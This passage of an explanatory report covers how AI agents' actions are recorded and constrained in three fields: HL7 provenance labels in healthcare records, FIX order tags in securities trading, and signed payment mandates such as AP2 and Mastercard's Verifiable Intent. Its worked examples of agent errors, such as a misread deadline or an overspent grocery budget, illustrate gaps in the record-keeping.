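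In each case the search returns only a list of resources to review. HL7 stresses that a faulty model can still produce correct results. The laboratory reader may have misplaced the decimal point in only 50 of the 1,500 values, but staff still have to compare all 1,500 with their sources.

### A working system in two German practices

According to Health Samurai, Malte Sussdorff's software for the two German practices first turns speech into text and replaces identifying details with pseudonyms, so that the language model does not receive raw patient data. The model then extracts information from the text and suggests FHIR resources. The software saves these, with a provenance record attached, only after a doctor approves them.

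An unapproved suggestion never enters the record, so a doctor has at least seen everything the model contributes. In Moehrke's terms, this is data that an AI suggested and a person approved. But a hospital that received it with only the AIAST label could not tell whether anyone had reviewed it.

Sussdorff said the work took little time because the guide was written well enough for his AI coding agent to help with the change across the whole chain. He reported no error rates, so it is unclear how often the doctors catch the model's mistakes.

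There is also little evidence yet that the labels work between products from different makers. At the September 2025 event, one system labelled AI-altered data and another recognised the labels, according to the *Connectathon 40 Track Report*. The guide was still an early draft then, and at least nine people took part in the track. Sam Schifman, one of the guide's writers, said in August that the team would test it again at HL7's September 2026 event. No results from that event appear to be public. A recall across two organisations would be a useful next test, because a recall depends on both recording the same AI system in the same way.

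### When one AI system feeds another

Sussdorff's software uses at least two AI systems in a row, one for speech and one for extraction. HL7 mentions possible ways to record such chains, such as a provenance record for each system or a link from each input to the system that produced it, but does not choose between them.

The choice affects how a clinic traces errors in a recall. Suppose the speech system transcribes a doctor's "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", and the extraction system copies that dose into a medication entry. If one provenance record lists both systems, a search for the speech system finds the medication entry. If each system has its own record, the same search finds only the transcript, and the clinic needs a second search for everything that used the transcript as input. Software written for a shared record would stop at the transcript and miss the incorrect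 medication entry.

The second arrangement also requires the clinic to keep the transcript, because a provenance record has to point to a resource. Sussdorff's team keeps it, but in HL7's example of an AI-assisted appointment, the AI writes a temporary analysis that the clinic discards, and only the doctor's final report enters the record. Discarding the analysis protects privacy and keeps the record short. If several AI systems worked on it, though, the clinic would have to name them all in the final report's provenance or have no record of them.

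Labels can also differ along the chain. According to Health Samurai, Sussdorff's team marks its transcripts as "dictation asserted", a separate code for data that began as dictation. HL7 leaves that code out of the AI guide, even though dictation software may use AI. A recipient that looks only for AIAST would miss a transcript with only the dictation code. Using both codes is safer, since HL7 requires AIAST for any AI influence.

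### Limiting what an agent may do

Labels and provenance records describe what an AI system has already written, but do not restrict what it can write. An agent that enters ten times the correct dose still complies with HL7's guide if it labels the entry correctly.

The labels also leave out most of what an agent reads. An agent might search a patient's full history, try to open a psychiatric note, be refused, and then write two lines about blood pressure. The provenance record covers those two lines and the data used to write them. The search and the refusal belong in an audit trail, which is a log of activity on the system. HL7 recommends keeping an audit trail alongside provenance records, but the guide does not define its format.

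Restrictions on an agent have to take effect before it acts. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, the US government guide, advises organisations to limit whether an agent may write data, which types of resource it may see, and how far back in time it may look. Each request should also be traceable to a particular user, agent and organisation. According to the guide, the standards for identifying agents and delegating authority to them are still evolving.

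A provenance record can refer to a restriction on an AI system. In HL7's older sample, an optional field links to a policy called "ai-authorized-CDS", where CDS stands for clinical decision support. The link would not stop the system from breaking the policy, but an investigator could read the policy later and judge whether the system had complied.

The most detailed work on restrictions comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The coalition asked a group on agents to define healthcare extensions for MCP and A2A (CHAI, *Use Case Work Groups*, 2026). The group's leads come mostly from companies that sell software or information to healthcare organisations, along with Duke University. On 29 July, CHAI (2026) released the resulting best practice guide and framework for testing agents, both of which are voluntary.

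The central safeguard in CHAI's guide is that an authenticated person must confirm an agent's output before it enters the health record. The record must also show which data points the agent added or changed. Sussdorff's software works in a similar way. Under HL7's draft, a clinic can name the verifier in the provenance record and label the individual elements an agent influenced, but both are optional. A clinic that wants to follow CHAI's guide would have to require both in its own rules.

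Approval is also the safeguard most likely to weaken as agents do more. At 30 seconds each, approving the example clinic's 6,000 labelled resources would take 50 hours. A clinic under pressure may let staff approve entries in batches, and the record would look the same as if they had checked each one. CHAI suggests designing safety measures by asking clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same task, then considering errors that a person would rarely make, such as continuing without asking for help when it is needed.

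CHAI's rules also cover data passed between agents, which should carry a statement of its permitted purpose and what the patient consented to. If a patient agreed to share records for treatment, and a scheduling agent passes them to an analytics agent for market research, the analytics agent must refuse the work. HL7's AI label does not include this information.

CHAI wants agents that answer the phone to escalate every call that includes a clinical warning sign. A caller who mentions chest pain while booking a check-up should reach a human, even if the clinic has tuned the agent to minimise transfers. In the guide, CHAI also advises against using agents where a fixed, tested procedure would do. This is sensible for the laboratory reader, which does the same narrow job every time and has little need to plan its own steps.

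Testing an agent is harder than testing the laboratory reader, because an agent may take different steps each time. CHAI's testing framework, *Agentic AI*, recommends that experts review the steps an agent plans to take, or that testers compare them with a set of acceptable plans. It covers agents that use tools over several steps and leaves out chatbots that do not act on other systems. Its interactive version sorts the measurements by six types of action, such as calling a tool or writing code, and by ten areas of risk.

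A hospital needs an inventory of its agents before it can restrict them or give each one a Device entry. One health system in CHAI's group found about three times as many agents built with approved low-code tools (which let staff create software with little programming) as uses that had passed formal review, though this is a single anecdote.

The coalition left the technical design open because it expects the technology to change faster than the principles. As a result, two vendors can follow the guide and still write the consent statement in different ways. An agent cannot apply a statement it cannot read, so the vendors would need a shared field for it.

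## Marking automated decisions in a securities order

Exchanges and regulators began requiring firms to mark automated orders well before AI agents existed. Since 2011, CME Group's US futures exchanges have required every order to show whether a person or a program entered it. Since 2018, EU law has required trading venues to record which person or algorithm was responsible for an order. FIX has fields for both purposes. Neither rule has a separate category for AI agents, so an order from a language model is marked the same way as one from a fixed formula.

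### The person or algorithm responsible

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) separates two decisions in a trade. An investment decision algorithm determines which security to buy or sell, and an order execution algorithm determines how to carry out that decision, for instance by splitting a large order into small ones. A portfolio manager can choose the shares and leave the execution to a broker's algorithm.

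*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) sets out the records that trading venues must keep, partly to help regulators detect market manipulation. Under its article *Identification of the relevant parties*, a venue records the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and the one responsible for the execution. Both entries refer to a person or algorithm within the venue's member, the firm that submits the order, such as a broker, so they do not identify a client's AI agent that decided to buy.

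A similar rule covers the reports that firms send to regulators about completed trades. *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires a firm to identify the decision maker only when it trades for itself or for a client who has given it discretion. If several people made the decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. If an algorithm made it, the firm assigns the algorithm a designation. A fund manager covered by this rule that lets an agent pick shares would therefore have to report a designation for the agent. But this report is separate from the order, so the broker and the exchange may never see it.

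In an order, FIX records the responsible person or algorithm with its general structure for parties. Each party has an identifier, a role and a qualifier that shows what kind of party it is. Euronext's *Optiq OEG FIX 5.0 Messages* (2026), the specification for orders to that company's European exchanges, gives these codes:

| Decision | Role | Qualifier for a person | Qualifier for an algorithm |
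|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 12 (executing trader) | 24 | 22 |
| Investment decision | 122 (investment decision maker) | 24 | 22 |

Every new order must have the execution entry. The investment decision entry is required if the member trades for its own account, for a related party or as a liquidity provider, or if an algorithm made the decision. Orders from clients with direct electronic access, who reach the exchange through a member's connection, are exempt from the investment decision entry.

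The identifier is a short code. Members have until the end of the trading day to tell Euronext, through a web portal, what each code stands for. Euronext uses short codes because they reduce delays and keep sensitive details off the order connection, which is not encrypted.

Someone who reads only the order can see that an algorithm was responsible, but not what kind, because a one-line rule and an agent with a language model both get qualifier 22. A firm can give its agent its own short code, but no one can tell from the code whether the firm has rewritten the agent's prompt or switched models since the last order.

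### Tag 1028 and the hand on the keyboard

The US futures exchanges use a simpler field, Tag 1028, which holds Y for a manual order and N for an automated one. CME Group, whose exchanges include the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, has required the tag on every order to its electronic platform since 5 June 2011 and added the requirement to its rulebook in October 2012, according to its *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012). A competitor, ICE Futures U.S., made the tag compulsory on 3 October 2022, according to ICE's *Tag 1028 (“Manual Order Indicator”) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). ICE's European futures exchange uses the same codes.

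The definition of "manual" is narrow. In CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2019), an order counts as manual only if a person enters it directly, typically by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes to the exchange at once. If a trader types an order into software that then manages how it reaches the exchange, the order is automated. ICE also requires that no algorithm change the order's terms after the trader submits it.

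The exchanges also handle errors differently. CME rejects any order with a value other than Y or N, according to CME Group's *iLink 2 New Order*. ICE accepts an order with no value but may investigate it later.

FIX's own definition was more open to interpretation. As InfoReach's *Field ManualOrderIndicator (1028)* reproduces it, the field shows whether a firm "initially received" the order manually or whether someone entered it manually. If a client phones in an order and the broker puts it into an execution algorithm, Y would fit the first half of the definition because the broker received the order manually, but the CME's rules require N. The exchanges had to settle the meaning themselves, and they could because each controls access to its own market.

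Tag 1028 is the closest thing in trading to healthcare's AIAST label, but it records whether a person or a system entered an order, whereas HL7's draft label tracks AI's influence. If an AI agent recommends buying 20 futures contracts and a trader types in exactly that order, the correct value is Y. If another trader decides on 20 contracts without any AI and gives the order to a simple execution algorithm, the correct value is N. A regulator who used the field to look for AI's influence would therefore pick out the second order and miss the first.

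The field does cover futures orders that an agent places itself. Interactive Brokers' *IBKR TWS API* (2024) records that the broker added tag 1028 to the interface customers' own programs can use to trade, so that orders would comply with CME's rules. The broker warned that it could not give legal advice on which customers needed the field. A customer who connects an agent to this interface may therefore have to work out the correct value alone.

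In *ManualOrderIndicator (1028) not present in Multileg messages*, a user pointed out on FIX's forum that FIX had not included the ManualOrderIndicator field in its message for orders with several legs, such as an order to buy one contract and sell another together. A respondent advised ICE to submit a "gap analysis", a document describing what FIX lacks, to the Global Technical Committee, which maintains the protocol.

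### What a broker can report about its algorithm

The Global Technical Committee changes FIX through numbered extension packs, which it publishes as soon as they are ready, according to FIX Trading Community's *FIX Protocol Extension Packs*. The pack EP297, published on 29 April 2025, lets brokers tell clients which algorithm handled their order. It added three fields to the execution report, the message a broker sends to tell a client that some or all of an order has traded.

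LastAlgoID (tag 3098) identifies the algorithm behind the latest trade. AlgoTrialID (3097) is for randomised trials, in which a broker compares versions of an algorithm by assigning them to clients' orders. AlgoCertificateID (3012) refers to the certificate from the algorithm's testing. All three fields are published but optional.

A missing AlgoTrialID is also hard to interpret. Under the FIX Trading Community's definition, it can mean either that the order was not part of a trial or that the broker could not say whether it was.

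The certificate is potentially the most useful of the three for oversight, because it can be traced to a person. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to certify to trading venues that they have tested their algorithms. Hanno Klein, FIX's technical director, explains the procedure in slides for a June 2025 conference (Klein (2025), in *Nordic Trading Conference 2025*). An authorised employee provides the certificate, along with details of the algorithm and how the firm tested it. FIX defines four stages for a certificate: draft, approved, submitted and registered. In the approved and submitted stages, the message must name the authorising person.

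A certificate describes the algorithm at one moment, and Klein (2026), in *EMEA Trading Conference 2026*, calls it a "snapshot". This works well for software that changes only when its developers release a new version. An agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the documents it reads and a model that an outside supplier may update. If a firm revised the prompt every week and tested the agent each time, it would need about 50 certificates a year. If it kept one certificate all year, the identifier in the execution report would point to tests of an earlier version of the agent.

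FIX's recommended practices of June 2026 partly address this. According to The TRADE's *Strengthening testing and approval workflows amid algo trading recommendations from industry body*, they call for precise definitions of algorithms "beyond identifiers" and full documentation of the tests. They cover algorithms in general rather than agents in particular.

### Why the AI working group started with old fields

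The AI working group started in 2024. About 50 people came to a first meeting to gauge interest, and 20 then joined, according to *European AI Working Group* (Houstoun, 2024). Kevin Houstoun and Rebecca Healey were its first co-chairs, and one of its first aims was to write an AI strategy document.

Much of its work since then has dealt with existing data, such as the inconsistent broker tags that took one asset manager six months to map. Exchange specifications show the same problem on a small scale. Cboe's US exchanges take the capacity in which a firm trades from tag 47. Euronext takes it from tag 29 on new orders, although that tag normally describes the capacity in which a broker carried out the last trade. The New York Stock Exchange says it has its own tag for the strategy on orders it routes to brokers' algorithms, numbered 20046, which is in the range FIX reserves for private agreements.

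A developer can look up such differences once and write code for each exchange. An agent that has to interpret tags by itself is more likely to make a mistake. Suppose broker A uses 1 for its most urgent orders and broker B uses 1 for its least urgent. An agent that learned broker A's code would then send broker B the wrong number when placing an order meant to be spread over a day. B's algorithm might buy everything within minutes and push up the price, even though every field in the order was valid.

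Hanane Dupouy-Moualil, the BSG director who contributes to the group, told Global Trading that firms should begin with one agent and a very precise task. Her example is an agent that reads a client's order, works out what each tag means, matches the tags to the firm's strategies and proposes one of those strategies. She also wants tags to mean the same thing everywhere so that a client can send an order to a second broker if the first has a problem.

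The group starts from three fields that came into general use after asset managers insisted on them: tag 29, tag 30 for the market where a trade took place, and tag 851 for whether the trade added or removed liquidity (offers to trade that others can accept). FIX has published recommended practices for all three. The group wants to extend this approach to an algorithm's certification, an order's urgency, and whether a machine led the execution decision and in what capacity. It plans to add a later layer for the agent's intent, its role in the workflow, and AI-generated audit data.

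| Information | FIX field | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person or algorithm responsible for a decision at the member | Party roles 12 and 122, with qualifier 22 or 24 | In force under EU rules |
| Manual or automated entry | Tag 1028 | In force at CME and ICE Futures U.S. |
| Broker's algorithm, trial version and test certificate | Tags 3098, 3097 and 3012 | Published in April 2025; optional |
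| Common meanings for tags 29, 30 and 851 | Existing tags | Recommended practices published |
| Urgency; whether a machine led the decision, and in what capacity | No common field for AI agents yet | Proposed |
| Agent intent, agent role and AI-generated audit data | None yet | Proposed for a later stage |

The certification identifier partly exists already. EP297 added AlgoCertificateID to execution reports, which lets a broker tell a fund about the broker's algorithm, but it did not add a field to orders where the fund could identify its own agent's certificate.

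None of the extension packs that Klein listed in March 2026, up to EP302, contains fields for an agent's intent or role. The packs cover topics such as securities lending, short selling in Korea and the EU's "consolidated tape", a combined feed of market data. No draft text for the agent fields appears to be public, so their exact meaning is still unclear.

"Machine-led" will need an especially careful definition. If an agent proposes an order and a trader approves it with one click, either could be said to have led the decision. Recording the agent's capacity could help, for instance with separate codes for choosing the shares, choosing the execution strategy and only filling in the form. Without such codes, firms would have to decide for themselves which orders count as machine-led, and two firms with the same setup could fill in the field differently.

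Klein notes that firms on the older FIX versions 4.2 and 4.4 may use standard fields from the latest version instead of inventing their own. A fund and its broker could therefore adopt new agent fields soon after publication without upgrading, although an exchange might reject the fields until it changed its own specification.

### One order from a fund's agent to an exchange

Suppose the pension fund wants to buy 10,000 shares, this time of a company listed on Euronext's Paris exchange. On Tuesday, a portfolio manager tells the fund's AI agent to buy them by Friday without moving the price. The agent chooses a broker's algorithm that spreads purchases in line with market volume, but it misreads the deadline and sets the algorithm to finish that afternoon.

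The fund sends the broker an order. This shortened version shows the main fields, with explanations after the slashes:

```
35=D              // new order
54=1              // buy
38=10000          // number of shares
847=1             // strategy: follow the volume-weighted average price
958=EndTime       // name of a setting for the algorithm
960=15:30         // value of that setting
```

The last two fields belong to a group that FIX provides for an algorithm's settings. The broker now knows what to buy, how, and by when, but not that an agent chose the strategy and the deadline, or what the manager had asked for. If the manager had wanted the shares that afternoon and typed the order by hand, the fields would be identical.

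The broker's algorithm splits the purchase into 40 orders of 250 shares and sends them to the exchange over the afternoon. Each one includes these fields:

```
35=D              // new order
38=250            // number of shares
448=40217         // short code for the broker's algorithm
452=12            // its role: executing trader
2376=22           // its type: algorithm
524=30856         // short code for the fund
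538=3             // its role: client
2384=23           // its type: firm or legal entity
```

The exchange can identify the broker, the fund and the broker's algorithm. The order has no entry for the investment decision, because nobody at the broker decided to buy these shares. The fund's agent, which set the terms of the whole purchase, does not appear in the order.

As the shares trade, the broker sends execution reports back to the fund:

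```
35=8              // execution report
32=250            // number of shares just bought
30=XPAR           // market: Euronext Paris
3098=VWAP-7       // the broker's algorithm
3012=CERT-0412    // its test certificate
```

If the broker fills in the optional fields, the fund learns a good deal about the broker's algorithm, but the broker learns nothing comparable about the fund's agent. The imbalance exists because clients asked for the fields to find out how brokers handled their orders, while brokers have had less reason to ask how clients reach their decisions.

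| Step | What the fields record | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fund to broker | Shares, quantity, strategy, deadline | That an agent chose the strategy and deadline; the manager's instruction |
| Broker to exchange | Broker, fund, the broker's algorithm | The fund's agent and everything it decided |
| Broker to fund | Each trade, the broker's algorithm, its certificate | Why the fund's agent chose this algorithm |

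Suppose the purchases push the price up by 2%, and the manager wants to know what went wrong. The execution reports show that the broker's algorithm met the deadline it received, but none of the messages shows that the deadline was wrong. An algorithm identifier for the agent would show only which system chose the strategy, not whether that system followed a fixed rule or used a language model, or what the manager had told it to achieve.

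A field for intent might reveal the mistake, depending on who fills it in. If the fund's software copied "by Friday" from the manager's instruction, the broker's system could detect that the order's deadline was three days too early and request confirmation. If the agent filled in the field, it would probably write "by this afternoon", because that is how it interpreted the instruction. The field would then match the order's deadline, and the error would look deliberate.

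A different route to market would change little. If the fund had direct electronic access, its orders would include a code for that, but the exchange would still receive no entry for the investment decision. If the fund were buying futures at the CME through a broker's algorithm, each order would have an N in tag 1028, even if the manager had typed the original order, because the broker's algorithm alone makes the order automated.

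The existing fields work best for a firm that is a member of the exchange and trades its own money. If the firm's agent decides to buy, the order must include an investment decision maker with the qualifier for an algorithm. The exchange then knows that a machine chose the trade, and the firm can be asked what the short code refers to.

### Why the agent's reasoning should stay in the fund's logs

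According to Global Trading, the working group wants a record that lets people and software compare what a firm meant to do at each stage with what it did. A few well-defined codes could provide this. The group does not plan to put every choice a model makes into FIX messages. The agent's full reasoning would be a poor fit for an order, mainly because it would reveal too much.

If the 10,000 shares are the first part of a plan to buy 100,000, the agent's reasoning would probably mention the plan, and anyone who read it could buy ahead of the fund and sell to it at a higher price. The broker does not need this information to carry out the first order. An intent field raises a milder version of the same problem. An entry such as "low urgency" helps the broker and reveals little, but "first of ten purchases" reveals the plan. Neither the reasoning nor the intent field belongs in the 40 orders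 to the exchange, because others may be able to read them in transit. Euronext's connection, for example, is not encrypted.

Written explanations would also lengthen messages, which exchanges keep short to avoid delays. A 500-word explanation attached to each of the 40 orders would add 20,000 words. The exchange's software can check a code against a list or count how many orders came from agents, but it would need another AI system to interpret free text. A language model's explanation may differ from what actually produced its answer, so a recipient could easily give the text too much weight.

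Firms already keep much more detail about their trading than their messages contain. CME Group requires an audit trail of every message to and from its platform, timestamped to at least the millisecond, which firms must keep for at least five years and produce on request. The trail does not record the reasoning behind the messages. In the EU, firms also oversee the design of their algorithms internally. The chapter *General organisational requirements* requires compliance staff to understand in general terms how the firm's algorithms work, and to be able at all times to reach the people who can shut them down.

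A useful log for the fund's agent would contain the manager's instruction, the prompt, the model version, the data the agent read, the strategies it considered and the name of anyone who approved the order. With that log, the fund could compare "by Friday" with the 15:30 deadline and find the error in minutes. A-Team Insight reports that FIX has recommended that firms' inventories of AI systems be more detailed than traditional algorithm logs.

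The log also needs a link to the trade, such as the fund's order number stored with each entry. An investigator can then start from one of the 40 orders at the exchange, use the broker's records to find the fund's original order, and open the matching log entry. This fails if the link is missing from any firm's records. An identifier that stayed with the order from the fund to the exchange would be more reliable, and the proposed audit tags could do this without revealing anything about the fund's plans.

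The broker has to decide within seconds whether an unusual order is a mistake, and it cannot read the fund's log in that time. The fund also controls the log, so it could lose or alter entries before anyone asks for them. Putting a fact in the order gives the broker its own copy. That is a good reason to include a few facts there, such as that an agent chose the strategy and how urgent the purchase is, and to leave the rest in the log.

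## Proving what a customer authorised an agent to buy

Valid card details show that an AI agent can pay, but not that the customer wanted the purchase. If a customer asks for a $90 chair and the agent orders a $900 sofa, the card details are still valid. When the customer complains, the bank has the customer's word and perhaps the agent's log as evidence.

A signed mandate would give the bank better evidence. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In March 2026, Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Both define mandates that shops and payment companies can check by computer. Anyone may use them, but neither is a finished standard as of December 2026.

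### From a request to a signed purchase

Both formats rely on two common tools, digital signatures and hashes. The signer creates a digital signature with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample in which an agent may buy one limited-edition pair of shoes, from one shop, for up to $200. If the customer is away when the agent buys them, the purchase works like this:

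1. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate names the shoes and the shop. The payment mandate names the shop and the $200 limit.
2. A "trusted surface" shows both to the customer. This is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, for instance in a wallet app. The customer approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. They are now "open", because they set limits without referring to a particular purchase. Each also contains the agent's public key.
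3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a checkout document with the shoes and their price, $199.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates with its private key, one for the checkout and one for the payment. Each contains a hash of the shop's checkout document and a hash of the open mandate behind it.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the customer's card details. If they pass its checks, the provider returns a payment token for this purchase.
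6. The agent sends the token and the two checkout mandates to the shop, which runs its own checks and takes the payment. The shop and its payment processor then return signed receipts.

If the customer is present, they see the final basket and sign the closed mandates directly, so open mandates are unnecessary.

The customer's signature is only useful if the shop has a reason to trust it. One of the two ways AP2 offers to establish that trust is for a bank or another issuer to give the customer a digital credential, which then signs mandates for any agent the customer uses. AP2's sample of this method uses the digital payment credential that EMVCo is developing.

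Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can sign on the customer's behalf after getting consent. This is easier to set up, but shops and banks have to decide separately whether to trust each provider. The signature is also weaker evidence, because it shows only that the provider vouches that the customer approved. The provider must keep the signing key where the agent cannot reach it.

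### Turning "$300 a month" into fields

Now suppose a customer tells an agent to spend no more than $300 a month on groceries. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of limit, including the amount of each payment, the permitted payees, the permitted cards, a total budget and how often the agent may pay. A shortened payment mandate for November might look like this, with explanations after the slashes:

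```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",           // an open payment mandate
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
      "frequency": "ON_DEMAND" },            // the agent may pay repeatedly
    { "type": "payment.budget",
      "max": 300.00, "currency": "USD" },    // total for all payments
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ ... ] }                   // three named shops
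  ],
  "cnf": { ... },                            // the agent's public key
  "exp": 1796083200                          // expires at the end of November
}
```

Setting the frequency to "ON_DEMAND" allows several baskets. "MONTHLY" would require about a month between payments, which would block the second basket. The budget has no set period, so it does not reset on 1 December. A customer who wants a monthly limit can let the mandate expire and sign a new one each month.

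A limit to "groceries" is harder to express. The first version of AP2 mentioned product categories as something a mandate could contain. The current version defines only two limits on the contents of a purchase: a list of shops and a list of specific products. The product list does not work across several checkouts, so it can't cover a month of shopping. That leaves the list of shops, which doesn't restrict the agent to groceries because many supermarkets also sell other goods, such as televisions.

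Some details of AP2 still need work. It defines the limit for a single payment in whole cents, yet one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which presumably means dollars. The budget example also appears to be in dollars, while the payments counted against it are in cents. A bank's software that failed to convert between the two would compare a $70 basket, recorded as 7000, with a budget of 300 and reject the purchase.

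AP2's provisions on reusing open mandates also conflict. To stop an agent from buying twice, AP2 forbids it to present an open mandate again unless the recipient rejected the previous attempt. But the recurrence limit exists to allow such reuse, presumably as an exception.

### Checking the chain

The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates and uses them to trace the purchase back to the customer. It checks that the customer, or a provider it trusts, signed the open mandate. It then checks that the closed mandate carries a valid signature from the agent named in the open one, and that the hash linking the two is correct. Finally, it compares the payment with each limit.

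The shop does the same with the checkout mandates. It also checks that the hash matches the latest version of the basket it signed. If the agent adds an item after signing, the hash no longer matches, and the shop has to refuse.

These links make a stolen mandate much less useful. A thief who copies an open mandate cannot close it without the agent's private key, and a closed payment mandate is valid for only one basket.

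AP2 requires ordinary, predictable software to carry out every check, even if the shop uses an AI agent to deal with customers. If the software does not recognise a limit, the check fails. This is the safe choice, but it slows the spread of new kinds of limit. Google lets others define them, so a group of supermarkets could create one for food, but a shop would have to reject every mandate that included it until its software supported it. The shop could then ask the customer to return and approve the basket themselves.

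If the customer later disputes the purchase, an investigator can recompute the hashes and see what the customer approved, what the shop offered and what the agent accepted. The shop holds the checkout mandate and the payment companies hold the payment mandate. AP2 does not yet define how to retrieve these documents or how long each party must keep them.

Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, expects the records to help resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". These records should settle many arguments about the facts, but who pays is a separate question. Both AP2 and Verifiable Intent leave the dispute procedure to others.

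### Showing each party only what it needs

If a customer's mandate names three shops, none of them needs to know about the other two. Selective disclosure lets the agent hide the other two names from each shop without invalidating the customer's signature.

When the agent drafts the mandate, it replaces each shop's name with a hash of the name combined with a random value, called a salt. The customer's signature covers the hashes. To buy from the second shop, the agent sends the mandate with only that shop's name and salt. The recipient computes the hash and finds it in the signed list, which shows that the customer approved the shop. The recipient cannot read the names of the other two shops.

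Without the salt, a shop could hash its competitors' names and look for matches. AP2 also lets the trusted surface add decoy hashes, so a shop that sees eight hashes cannot tell whether the customer approved eight shops or three.

Using two separate mandates also limits what each party sees. The shop sees what is in the basket but does not receive the payment mandate, which contains the $300 budget. The credential provider sees the shop and the amount, but only a hash of the basket. In a dispute, an investigator can use the matching hashes to link the two mandates.

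This protection has limits. A payment to a specialist pharmacy can reveal a lot about the customer even if the bank never sees the basket. AP2 also allows a shop to be its own payment processor, in which case it may see both mandates.

### Verifiable Intent's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) follows much the same design. Its chain has up to three layers, each containing the public key the recipient needs to check the next.

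| Layer | Who signs | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The customer's email address, the last four digits of the card, the public key of the customer's device | About a year |
| 2, customer present | The customer's device | The final basket and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, customer absent | The customer's device | The limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
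| 3, customer absent | The agent | The final payment, sent to the card network, and the final basket, sent to the shop | About 5 minutes |

In this design, a key on the customer's device always signs the approval, whereas AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign. AP2 recommends that a mandate last only as long as the task requires, and its example mandate for buying shoes expires after an hour. Mastercard's maximum is 30 days, which would allow a monthly grocery budget, although the customer would need to approve it twice in a 31-day month.

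Mastercard distinguishes between limits that software can enforce, such as amounts, payees and shops, and descriptions that only provide context, such as a product's name, brand, colour and size. If a customer asks for a blue tennis racket under $300 and the agent buys a red one for $280 from an approved shop, the purchase passes the enforceable checks. The description would still help the customer show that the agent bought the wrong racket.

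The published draft was at version 0.1 in the spring of 2026. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, and payment companies including Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay welcomed it. Their statements included no results from using it.

### The FIDO Alliance takes over the drafts

Two large companies had developed overlapping formats that could easily have competed. Both contributed their work to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which let people log in without a password.

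The FIDO Alliance announced its work on agents in April 2026. Its payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how agents prove that they act for a user.

Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that Google is transferring ownership of AP2 to the alliance. *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, published by the alliance, describes the two contributions as a foundation that the alliance's members will evaluate and develop further, so the transfer does not make AP2 a FIDO standard. The details above may therefore change, and a shop that builds software for AP2 now should expect to revise it.

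Visa's role in the payments group matters because a mandate is of little use if only one network can read it. Mastercard and Visa are also two of EMVCo's six owners, which should make it easier to fit FIDO's mandates to EMVCo's card specifications. The other four networks are less visible in this work.

### Four baskets of groceries

A signed mandate works well for one purchase, but the $300 grocery budget also needs a running total. Suppose the agent buys four baskets in November:

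| Basket | Shop | Amount | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $70 | $70 |
| 2 | B | $95 | $165 |
| 3 | A | $85 | $250 |
| 4 | C | $60 | $310 |

The first three purchases pass. The fourth is well under $300, and every signature on it is valid, but it takes the total $10 over the budget.

Shop C cannot detect this. It sees a $60 basket and confirmation that the customer approved the shop. It does not know about the other baskets or the budget. Shop A has made two sales worth $155, and it does not know about the other baskets or the budget either.

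The card issuer sees four payments totalling $310. From ordinary card messages alone, it can't tell that the customer set a limit, or which payments the agent made. The customer may also have spent $40 in person at shop B, and that payment would look much like the others.

The signed format is enough to enforce this budget if a single credential provider receives every payment mandate. AP2 requires whoever evaluates the budget to add each approved payment to a running total. With $250 already on record, the provider would refuse the fourth purchase because its $60 would take the total over the budget.

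That condition fails if the customer uses two cards, which AP2 allows. Suppose the agent pays for the first two baskets with one bank's card and the last two with another's, and each bank is the credential provider for its own card. The first bank counts $165 and the second $145. Each total is below $300, so both banks approve all the payments on their cards.

The agent could report the combined total, but then the safeguard would depend on the agent it is supposed to restrain. Each shop could add its sale to a signed list attached to the mandate, but shop C would then learn what the customer bought at A and B. A separate service could also keep the total.

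### EMVCo's shared record of intent

In its September draft, EMVCo proposed Intent Services, which would let the parties to a payment register a customer's mandate, look it up, refer to it in later messages and manage changes to it. The draft outlines the participants' roles and the data fields for registering a mandate, tracking its state and letting authorised parties look it up.

For the grocery budget, a useful record would probably include the $300 limit, the expiry date, a reference to the signed mandate, the amount spent and a status such as active or cancelled. When the second bank received the $60 request, the service could report that only $50 was left, even though part of the $250 already spent had gone through the first bank.

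| Party | What it can see at the fourth basket | Can it catch the extra $10? |
|---|---|---|
| Shop C | The $60 basket and its own place on the approved list | No |
| Issuer without the mandate | Payments on its own card | No |
| Credential provider with the mandate | The $300 limit and the purchases it handled | Only if it handled all four |
| Shared service | The $300 limit and the total of $250 | Yes, if participants report every purchase |

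EMVCo presents the service as a complement to formats such as Verifiable Intent. That makes sense because a signature proves what the customer approved at one moment, while the service would track what has happened since. Finovate points out in its coverage of the draft that the parties need to know whether a mandate is still valid and how much of it the agent has used.

If the customer lowers the budget to $250 after the third basket, the old mandate still has a valid signature for $300. AP2 advises agent developers to let customers manage their active mandates and to keep mandates short-lived. But if a faulty agent sends the old mandate to a bank, the bank has no obvious way to tell that the customer has replaced it unless it can check a shared record.

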